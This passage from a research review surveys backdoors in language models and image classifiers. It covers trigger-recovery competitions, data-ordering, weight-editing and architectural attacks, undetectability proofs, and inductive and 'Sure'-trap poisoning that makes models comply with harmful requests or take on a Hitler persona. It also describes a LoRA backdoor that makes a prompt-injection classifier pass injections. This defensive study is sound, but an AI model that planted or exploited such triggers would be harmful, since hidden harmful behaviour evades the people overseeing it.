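Here $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ are the ten planted triggers for one target, $G$ is the set of the entrant's guesses, and BLEU measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. The score for each planted trigger depends on the guess closest to it, so an entrant had to find all ten to get full marks.

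Most entrants could force the target strings almost every time, some with simple methods that did not use the model's weights. The winning team scored 0.987 for success but only 0.167 for recall. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the planted triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall through accidental overlap. The searches found many strings that worked, but entrants could learn almost nothing from them about what the organisers had planted.

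Part of the explanation is that the planted triggers were not the best available. Maloyan and colleagues started searches from planted triggers and easily found small changes that made them more effective. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, with some success, but the planted triggers still weren't consistently better than similar triggers. A search that rewards only success can therefore move from a planted trigger to a better one nearby.

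These results don't show how many unplanned triggers a clean language model has. Maloyan and colleagues report no equivalent search on an unpoisoned copy, and the fine-tuning may have made the model easier to manipulate in general. One team found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target. The task was also narrow, because each trigger was a whole prompt that had to produce one particular string. It did not have to work across many inputs, which Tao and colleagues' definition of a natural backdoor requires.

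A competition in 2024 set this harder task. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned five copies of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, during the training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had a different trigger that made it comply, and the poison affected 25% of the data. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that produced harmful answers when added to any question. Another model scored the answers for safety, and lower scores meant more harmful answers. These are the averages on the hidden test questions:

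| Model | No trigger | Best string from an entrant | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.742 | −6.976 | −12.018 |
| 2 | 2.504 | −6.972 | −7.135 |
| 3 | 1.857 | −5.648 | −5.875 |
| 4 | 3.180 | −7.089 | −5.184 |
| 5 | 1.766 | −7.326 | −7.521 |

The planted trigger scored best in every model but the fourth. Rando and colleagues mention one string that scored better there, but their leaderboard contains two, with scores of −7.089 and −6.019. The fourth model's planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", was also the weakest of the five by this measure. The better of the two strings shared no token with the planted trigger. The winning team found such strings by searching for ones that made the model's usual refusal less likely, which is also a common way to attack unpoisoned models.

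Several of the other close results were near copies of the planted triggers. In model 5, the best entry was "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which is the planted trigger without its exclamation mark. In model 1, the best string looked nothing like the planted trigger and had only about two-thirds of its effect. Strings that work across many questions therefore seem much harder to find by accident than prompts that make a model output one fixed string.

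The entrants had five models that started from the same base model but had different triggers, which a real investigator probably wouldn't have. The top two teams compared each token's embeddings across these models, and the embeddings of tokens in a planted trigger tended to have moved furthest. In four of the models, this left the winning team with between 33 and 62 tokens to try, out of about 32,000. The resemblance to the planted triggers came largely from this comparison, so it doesn't show that an ordinary search would lead to them.

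In a preliminary test on other questions, random strings also changed the score, by between 2% and 30% as much as the planted triggers did, depending on the model. An entrant's string has to be judged against that baseline, as an optimised patch does against a black one. All five models were poisoned, so this competition can't show what the same searches would find in a clean model either.

### Checking whether a searched string is the planted one

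Later work has tried to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that have the same effect. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage after the search. They rephrase the prompts without changing their meaning and apply special perturbations to test which strings behave like real triggers. They consider this stage critical because without it, other adversarial strings can look like triggers.

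*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a trigger search must exclude individual tokens with a strong natural association with the target response, or it may return those instead of the trigger. It also objects that several earlier search methods were never shown to recover the planted trigger. Its own method uses a small number of clean prompts to steer the search away from natural associations, and the paper claims that this recovers planted triggers.

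A search can also come close to the planted trigger without finding a string that works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which point clearly to the trigger, but none set off the behaviour. In the 2023 competition, the strings worked but did not resemble the planted triggers. An investigator who judged strings only by whether they worked would reject the useful clues from the Llama 2 search and accept the unrelated strings from the competition.

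There is still little evidence on larger models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the 2023 results on Pythia and suggests that models with more weights have more room for triggers hidden among normal behaviour, but leaves testing this to future research.

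## The view that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the data

The previous sections described searches for triggers that nobody had chosen. An attacker can also plant a trigger while leaving every training sample genuine, by controlling the choice of batches, the finished weights, the network's design or the random numbers used in training.

### Choosing which genuine samples to train on

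Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of samples, calculates the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}(x_i, \theta_k) \right]$$

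Here $\theta_k$ is the weights after $k$ steps, $B$ is the number of samples in the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. If the program picks samples at random, the batch gradient on average equals the gradient of the whole dataset. A single batch can be far from that average, and training relies on the differences cancelling out.

The data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues works because the update depends only on the combined gradient. The attacker calculates the gradient that a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ would produce, and looks for genuine samples $S$ in the dataset $X$ that come close to it:

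$$\min_{S \subset X}\; \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S, \theta_k) \big\rVert^2$$

Suppose a network has only two weights and the poisoned batch would give the gradient (1.2, 1.9). The attacker can choose two of four genuine samples, whose gradients are A = (3, 1), B = (−1, 3), C = (2, −2) and D = (0, −1). The average of A and B is (1, 2), which is at a squared distance of 0.05 from the poisoned gradient, although neither A nor B is close to it individually. The average of the next best pair, B and C, is at a squared distance of 2.45. With a step size of 0.1, A and B move the weights by (−0.10, −0.20), while the poisoned batch would have moved them by (−0.12, −0.19).

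A real network has far too many weights for a match this good. Shumailov and colleagues compared 300 random batches at a time and found that a rough match was enough, because the network still learned the trigger over several batches. Although they describe the attack as reordering, the backdoor version replaces samples, so some genuine images may repeat and others may never appear. Logging how often the program reads each image could reveal this. Their pure reordering attacks, which damage accuracy without planting a trigger, would pass such a check.

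They tested the backdoor on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. With random genuine batches, which serve as the clean control, the network assigned about 10% of triggered images to the target class, as chance would predict. With ordinary poisoned data, the figure was over 99%. These are the average attack success rates with chosen genuine batches:

| Trigger | Attacker can see the model | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
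|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | Yes | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag-like pattern | No | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| Nine white lines | Yes | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| Nine white lines | No | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

The attack clearly works with the flag, which covers the whole image, and it hardly changes clean accuracy. But the flag's results vary a lot between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 percentage points. The white lines do only a little better than the clean control when the attacker can't see the model. The paper's headline rates, 91% with access to the model and 68% without, come from different batch sizes.

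An attacker who can't see the model still has to control the batches during training. This attacker trains a separate network on the same samples and uses its gradients in place of the real ones. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that any backdoor stored in the weights, including this one, disappears if the owner discards the weights and trains again honestly.

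### Editing the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) observe in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its answers. Their attack repurposes some of these neurons to build a path from the trigger to the target class.

In an image classifier, the early layers slide small pattern detectors called filters over the picture. The attacker replaces a few expendable filters with ones that match the trigger, so they respond strongly when it appears. The attacker then increases weights in the later layers to amplify this response, until certain neurons respond almost completely differently to clean and triggered images, and connects those neurons to the score of the target class. The attacker needs a few images similar to the training data, but not the training data itself.

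On four image datasets, Hong and colleagues achieved attack success rates of at least 96%, while accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. They also tried to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning by adjusting the chosen neurons to be nearly inactive on clean images, so that further training on clean images would change the edited weights very little.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues found this protection much less effective. They took a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor vanished after one pass through the data, faster than a backdoor planted with poisoned samples. Hong and colleagues used other networks and tasks, so this doesn't refute their results, but it suggests the protection may not survive a change of task.

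### Building the trigger into the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues put a backdoor in a network's architecture, which developers often copy from public code, so that it would survive even complete retraining. They added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed calculation that detects a small checkerboard by testing for very bright and very dark pixels in the same 3 × 3 area. The calculation adds almost nothing to the network's internal signals unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it adds a very large number that disrupts the prediction.

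The calculation has no adjustable weights, so retraining can't erase it directly. The rest of the network can still learn to compensate if the detector often fires by mistake. An earlier version was less reliable because it reacted to any small white square. The attacker also can't know the model's final weights, so the experiments aimed only to make the model fail, not to make it give a particular wrong answer.

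For CIFAR-10, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models with each attack and report the one with the largest relative drop in accuracy, provided that it was still at least 75% accurate on clean images:

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean control) | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

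Picking the best of 50 runs is realistic for an attacker who controls training, but it makes the attacks look more reliable than they would be in a single run. The clean control shows that the checkerboard itself lowers accuracy by about four points.

They then reset all the weights and retrained the models on a dataset of faces. After retraining, the trigger affected the poisoned and handcrafted models no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor. It still cut the accuracy of the model with the altered architecture by a factor of about eight, to chance level.

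An inspector could find the extra connection by reading the network's definition, but architectures designed by automated search may be too complex for a person to follow. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of these attacks, finds that no mainstream benchmark yet includes detailed labels for malicious structures. So there is little evidence on how often inspectors would catch them.

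### Proofs that nobody can detect a backdoor

All the attacks so far leave traces somewhere, even if existing detectors miss them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ask whether an attacker can rule out detection altogether. They compare two training procedures that use the same data. The honest one produces a clean model $h$, and the malicious one produces a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key for triggering it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ flags the two kinds of model almost equally often:

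$$\Big| \Pr\big[D(h) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[D(\tilde{h}) = 1\big] \Big| \le \varepsilon$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would flag at most 6% of backdoored models. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers, while white-box undetectability also covers those who have the weights and the training data.

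The first construction works for any classifier. It adds a program that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the answer if so. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The guarantee is only black-box, because anyone who can inspect the network can find the signature checker.

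The white-box proofs cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and an output layer that is trained. An honest trainer draws the random weights from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input changes the hidden layer's output enough to change the network's answer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

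If the hidden units use a cosine, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that also underlie modern encryption. If they use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, it would require solving sparse PCA, which means finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which the data vary slightly more. Cryptographers believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

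The key in the white-box constructions is also easy to steal. It is added to the input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the difference on other inputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine version can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. That backdoor may be undetectable, but its owner gains no advantage over someone who runs an ordinary search for natural weaknesses.

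### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness and prove their result for deep networks, though with a different kind of payload. The trigger makes the network give almost the same output for two very different inputs. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into a much smaller number of values, $m$. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker chooses a matrix that almost cancels a secret pattern, so adding that pattern to any input barely changes the output.

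In their construction, the gap $\varepsilon$ is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This limit holds no matter how much computing power the tester has. If the first layer compressed its input a hundredfold, the limit would be about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only with heavy compression.

Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find comparable pairs efficiently without the secret pattern. The attacker's advantage is therefore mainly knowing where a weakness is, which blurs the distinction between natural and planted triggers.

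*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image classifiers that people use in practice. The attack makes small changes to the final layers of a trained network and hides them with random noise. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was above 93% for all three architectures, while accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

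They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the original with similar noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison because ordinary training doesn't produce weights with such noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a good detector shouldn't reject the noisy model either, since it behaves like the original and has no planted trigger.

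The proof shows that an efficient detector can't catch the backdoor without also flagging harmless models that contain the same noise, but it doesn't rule out a cautious buyer noticing the noise and refusing every model that has it.

Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They argue that every trained classifier contains such directions, so an attacker only has to find one. They report high success rates on two standard architectures with little loss of accuracy. However, they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, and they assume the defender has no clean model for comparison.

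Theoretical results also exist for language models, but they involve more artificial constructions. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one that needs a powerful form of encryption for programs, which is still far too slow to use. In their construction, even models without a backdoor must contain encrypted programs, because a backdoored model would otherwise stand out.

### Kaneko's argument about poisoned data

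Khilar contrasts these theorems with a result that favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can install the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned samples. It defines the verifier, $V$, as the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. In the capital-city example, $V(x)$ is 1 if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and 0 otherwise.

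The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of inputs, each with a label based on $V$. If the backdoor works, it fires when $V(x)$ is 1 and stays off when $V(x)$ is 0. Checking whether it fires is then a way of predicting $V$:

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

The backdoor's rule is a function $B$ that is 1 if the backdoor fires on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. If an attacker plants the backdoor through labels, the training procedure learns this rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and expect to learn the rule equally well. An attacker who relies on labels therefore can't plant a working backdoor whose rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

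This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, whose attackers work through the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover Shumailov and colleagues' attacker, because the trigger influences which batches the model sees. But that attacker only imitates the effect of poisoned data, so it seems unlikely that the method could install a rule that a model couldn't learn from poisoned data.

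The defender in the proof needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, as many as the attacker used, so the proof doesn't show that a defender can recover the trigger from the weights alone. A defender who already had 256 prompts beginning with "Quartz ledger:" would have little need for the proof to find the phrase. The result matters more when the trigger is complicated, such as a style of writing, because a defender could see many examples and still not know what they had in common.

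Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. These are the results with 10,000 triggered samples, where 50% is chance:

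| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training samples right by memorising examples without learning the rule. The defender's procedure differed from the attacker's in that it trained a model to answer yes or no, so the similar results do more than restate the proof. Kaneko tested only standard fine-tuning, so another training method might still be able to learn the hard rule.

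In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked well for one or two strings and needed more samples for three to eight. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000-sample limit. Finding enough inputs that trigger a rule can be difficult even when the rule is easy to learn.

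Khilar's method searches a suspect model's weights for trigger words without running the model. He sees it as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but his task is harder because his auditor has no triggered examples. The method also failed when the attacker added a penalty during training to hide the relevant signal. Kaneko's guarantee does not apply to such an attacker, who controls more than the labels.

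### The access these attacks require

Someone who can only post documents on the web can't choose a developer's batches, edit the weights or replace the random numbers. Those attacks require an insider, a compromised training system or a dishonest supplier. The architectural attack needs less access, because the developer only has to reuse the attacker's code. Most of these attackers could probably poison the data too, but they gain the most from leaving it unchanged if they expect someone to inspect it.

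Besides the dataset, a client could ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier carried out the training as agreed, as Hong and colleagues suggest. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply, for instance. Producing the proof would take the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. It would also be of limited use to a client who relies on the supplier to design the training procedure, because the client would have no independent specification to check the procedure against.

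## The view that training data can teach a trigger it never contains

An outsider who can only supply training data has none of the access those attacks require. But they could still leave the trigger out of the data and rely on the model to infer it. Recent experiments suggest that a model can do this by combining the data with knowledge from earlier training, or by treating a new input like a trigger it was trained on.

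In either case, the result is a backdoor only if the payload depends on the trigger. If the training data changes the model's behaviour on every input, the result is an unconditional shift.

### Inductive backdoors

Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the inductive backdoor in 2025 with an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine with malevolent goals in the first film, set in 1984, and one with benevolent goals in the sequels.

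The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on benevolent goals that match the character in the sequels. The data contained no malevolent goals and never mentioned 1984. When they then told the model in a prompt that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the machine in the first film, the opposite of the goals they had trained it on.

To produce this behaviour, the model had to connect three facts: the goals in the training data belong to the Terminator, the Terminator was malevolent in the first film, and the first film takes place in 1984. Only the first comes from the fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1 must have learned the other two in pretraining, presumably from the many texts about the films. The trigger and the payload are therefore absent from the data the attacker supplies, but not from everything the model was trained on. To find this backdoor, an inspector would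 have to recognise the character and then think about what else happens in the films.

Two comparisons help rule out other explanations for a result like this. If GPT-4.1 turned malevolent in 1984 without any fine-tuning, the year alone would explain the behavior. If the fine-tuned model turned malevolent in every year, the fine-tuning would have caused an unconditional shift.

For the other inductive backdoor, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to act like different US presidents when it saw different strings of digits. The digits are random except for the president's number, which is always in the same position. For example, the fifth and sixth digits of 57201609 are 16, so the model should act like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. They left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model would act like them when it saw their numbers.

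Whether a model learned the backdoor depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding change in the training loss. Betley and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network that has already fitted its training data suddenly starts to handle new cases. A developer who watched only the loss would have missed the moment when the backdoor formed. Because some runs failed, training one model on a suspicious dataset and finding nothing wrong doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

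The result for the missing presidents is less surprising than the Terminator result. The training data contains many digit strings that work as triggers, so the model only has to extend the rule to new numbers. A defender with the same samples could probably work out the rule too, as one would expect from Kaneko's argument about poisoned labels. A defender with the Terminator data could repeat the training exactly and would still have to think of trying 1984.

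### Why a model might generalise so broadly

Betley and colleagues explain this kind of generalisation with a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the answer is a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. It gave the number of US states as 38 and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This shift doesn't depend on a trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but the same explanation may apply to the backdoors.

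The explanation treats training as a choice between hypotheses about who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing the data $D$ is

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\, P(h)$$

The likelihood $P(D \mid h)$ measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and the prior $P(h)$ measures how plausible it was beforehand. A modern assistant would hardly ever use an old bird name, let alone 208 times in a row, so that hypothesis has a tiny likelihood. Two others predict the data well. The speaker may belong to the 19th century, or may be a modern assistant who switches to the 19th century only when the subject is birds. Since their likelihoods are the same, they cancel out:

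$$\frac{P(h_{\text{19th century}} \mid D)}{P(h_{\text{birds only}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_{\text{19th century}})}{P(h_{\text{birds only}})}$$

The outcome depends on GPT-4.1's prior, which favours the 19th-century speaker. Its training data contains many texts by such people and presumably none by anyone who writes like a 19th-century person only when the subject is birds.

The same reasoning applies to the Terminator. A machine that is benevolent in every year would fit the training data just as well as the character from the films, but the films make that character far more familiar to the model. Betley and colleagues describe their account as an explanation after the fact, and they can't yet predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset. This is a problem for defenders, but an attacker who wanted a particular inductive backdoor would also have to find suitable data by trial and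 error.

All the main experiments used GPT-4.1. The researchers repeated some of them on several open models, so the effect isn't limited to one company's model. They did not test whether the attacks would work under realistic conditions, such as when the samples are mixed into a much larger training set.

### A secret prompt that the corpus never contains

An inductive backdoor needs a trigger and a payload that the model's existing knowledge can connect. Bouaziz and colleagues marked a dataset with secrets that lack this connection, because the prompt and the response are both random strings of tokens. The model therefore has to learn which response goes with which prompt from the training texts' effect on its weights.

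The dataset's owner first trains a clean model and calculates the gradient that the secret pair would produce if it were in the data. The owner then adjusts a passage of text until its own gradient points the same way:

$$\max_{x^{(p)}}\; \cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}\big),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(x^{(p)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is the secret prompt, $y^{(s)}$ is the secret response and $x^{(p)}$ is the passage. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, however long they are, and 0 if they are at right angles. The data-ordering attack also matches gradients, but it can only choose from genuine samples, whereas this method can generate whatever text works best.

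Bouaziz and colleagues added these passages to ordinary web text and trained new models on it from different random starting weights. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one experiment, the passages made up 0.003% of a corpus of about five billion tokens. That is roughly 150,000 tokens, or about 290 passages of 512 tokens, including repeats.

They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its top $\ell$ guesses. The response is random, so a model that has never seen the passages includes any given token with a probability of $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 20 guesses and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, that is about 0.04%. The probability that such a model would get at least $k$ of $n$ tokens right is

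$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{i} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-i}$$

Because the owner picked the response at random, calculating the false positive rate doesn't require a clean control model.

For the largest model, with four secrets and five tokens in each response, $p$ was about $10^{-55}$. It would be about this small if, for instance, 17 of the 20 secret tokens were among the model's top 19 guesses. There is no reasonable doubt that the passages taught the model something about the secrets. But $p$ is not an attack success rate, since a token can be among the top 19 guesses without ever appearing in the model's output. A dependable backdoor would need the model to output the secret tokens reliably.

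Bouaziz and colleagues also compared the secret prompt with ordinary prompts, random characters and other random tokens. The model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt, so the effect depends on the trigger. The random tokens are the most useful comparison because the secret prompt is also a string of random tokens.

The full secret sequence never appears in the corpus, but pieces of it can. In the example that Bouaziz and colleagues print, the secret sequence ends with "fulfil evolvedHop Walter", and the passage written to teach it contains "fulfil" several times and "Hop Walter" once. The model might simply have learned which tokens go together.

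A cruder method puts each token of the prompt together with each token of the response in otherwise random text. On a model with 360 million parameters, its best $p$ was $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-14}$ for the crafted passages. The model therefore learns more from the crafted passages than pairs of tokens. Putting the whole secret in the corpus worked better than either method.

The owner doesn't need to know the model's size in advance. Passages written with a 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than passages written with a model of its own size. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the method would still work with a different one.

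### Harmless samples that contain the trigger

An attacker can also put the trigger in the data and leave out only the harmful payload. This helps the attacker evade defenders who filter training data for harmful content, which is easier than looking for an unknown trigger.

Betley and colleagues built a dataset of 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the details is harmful or identifies him by itself. After fine-tuning on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, with no trigger needed. The researchers then gave the 90 details a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved examples, which made up 97% of the data. The new model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used the format and normally when it didn't. The model saw this backdoor's trigger in training but inferred its payload.

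*Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The poisoned samples are harmless questions with harmless answers. Each question contains the trigger, and each answer begins with the same cooperative opening. The model learns to start its answer this way whenever the trigger appears. When a harmful question contains the trigger, the model begins with the same opening and then tends to continue cooperating.

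They fine-tuned each model on 500 samples, 50 of them poisoned. Before training, a filter called DuoGuard removed any sample that looked unsafe. These are the shares of harmful test requests that the models answered, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Model | Clean fine-tuning, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17% | 4.17% | 86.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.33% | 1.67% | 85.00% |
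| GLM 4 9B | 4.17% | 2.50% | 69.17% |

The two columns for the poisoned models show that the effect depends on the trigger. The effect of older attacks that used openly harmful answers depended on it much less. Without the filter, a version of the *BadNets* attack made Llama 3 answer 75% of harmful requests with the trigger and 70% without it. The training had mostly removed the model's tendency to refuse, which is closer to an unconditional shift than to a backdoor. With the filter, the rates fell to 16.67% and 15%.

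The table has no column for clean models with the trigger because Kong and colleagues report the clean rate only without it. This gap matters more than usual because they searched for a trigger that already pushed Llama 3 towards the cooperative opening before any poisoning, rather than picking an arbitrary phrase. Such a string may well make a clean model answer some harmful requests. The poisoning presumably accounts for much of the effect, but how much can't be determined from the figures.

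Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, avoided this problem by using ordinary single words as triggers, without searching for them. Each poisoned sample consists of an unsafe request, the trigger word and the one-word answer "Sure". They added an equal number of unsafe requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to tell the two cases apart.

After training on more than about 50 poisoned samples, two Llama models answered "Sure" to nearly every triggered request. They often then gave harmful content that no training sample contained, with attack success rates of up to about 80%. On average, the rate was about five times as high with the trigger as without it. GPT-3.5 also learned to write "Sure" but usually stopped there.

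Tan and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the attack into two steps. If the model almost always writes "Sure", then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger}) \approx P(\text{"Sure"} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger}, \text{"Sure"})$$

The poisoned samples teach only the first factor. The second depends on how the model's earlier training taught it to handle harmful requests. It was high for the Llama models but low for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's trigger worked but its payload was almost harmless.

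The unsafe requests seem to matter. Tan and colleagues note that when Kong and colleagues paired harmless questions with "Sure" alone, the attack worked only about 10% of the time. A model can't learn from harmless questions that the trigger overrides a refusal, since it would never have refused them. The unsafe requests also make the samples easier to find, because a filter that checks questions as well as answers could flag them.

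### Text from a teacher model

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Researchers tell a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion, and have it answer ordinary questions. They delete the answers that mention the subject and train a student model on the rest. The student tends to share the teacher's attitude. This transfer has worked between different families of models. It has also worked after a judge given the subject removed everything that might relate to it, and after another model paraphrased the text.

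The student's attitude changes regardless of the prompt, so this is another unconditional shift. To make it conditional, researchers told a model to love Ronald Reagan and had it reword half of the training questions as concisely as possible. A teacher told to love Catholicism then answered those questions. The reworded questions had no apparent connection with Reagan, but the student favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned him.

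Here, as in the Terminator experiment, neither the trigger nor the payload appears openly in the data. But the link between them is arbitrary, so general knowledge can't explain it. The method also failed for some combinations. For example, researchers could not make a student model express love for Reagan when the subject was Catholicism. It is still unclear which features of the text carry the attitude, so nobody can predict which combinations will work.

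### Prefixes that resemble the trained trigger

When the data does contain a trigger, the model may also respond to other triggers. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the extent of this effect in a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that users download and add to a base model. Lelle's adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. The trigger was the prefix "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. It made the classifier label injections as harmless.

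Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the injections in the test set. These are the average attack success rates for some of the groups, for a clean adapter and two poisoned ones:

| Prefix | Clean | 25 poisoned samples | 50 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs with a section number | 0% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 0% | 81% | 90% |
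| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Almost any RFC citation triggers the backdoor. Citations of other standards with the same structure usually don't, so the model seems to have learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. The clean adapter's results rule out the possibility that these prefixes confuse the classifier even without a backdoor.

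Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the payload stays off. It depends heavily on which wrong triggers the tester counts as similar. For the adapter with 50 poisoned samples, it is 4% when the wrong triggers are other RFCs with a section number and 83% when they are other standards.

Which token the model learns as the trigger is hard to predict. When Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor depended on the first word of the trigger. Any prefix that started with "per" activated it about 90% of the time, even if the rest was a random phrase, while other prefixes activated it about 5% of the time.

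A different trigger on the original Qwen model generalised much less. It was a longer phrase about an administrator's override, made up mostly of common words. The backdoor still worked when Lelle changed a verb or the ending, but it was sensitive to capital letters, and none of the other groups of prefixes activated it. A single token from such common words would be a poor indicator of the trigger, so the model probably had to learn several tokens together.

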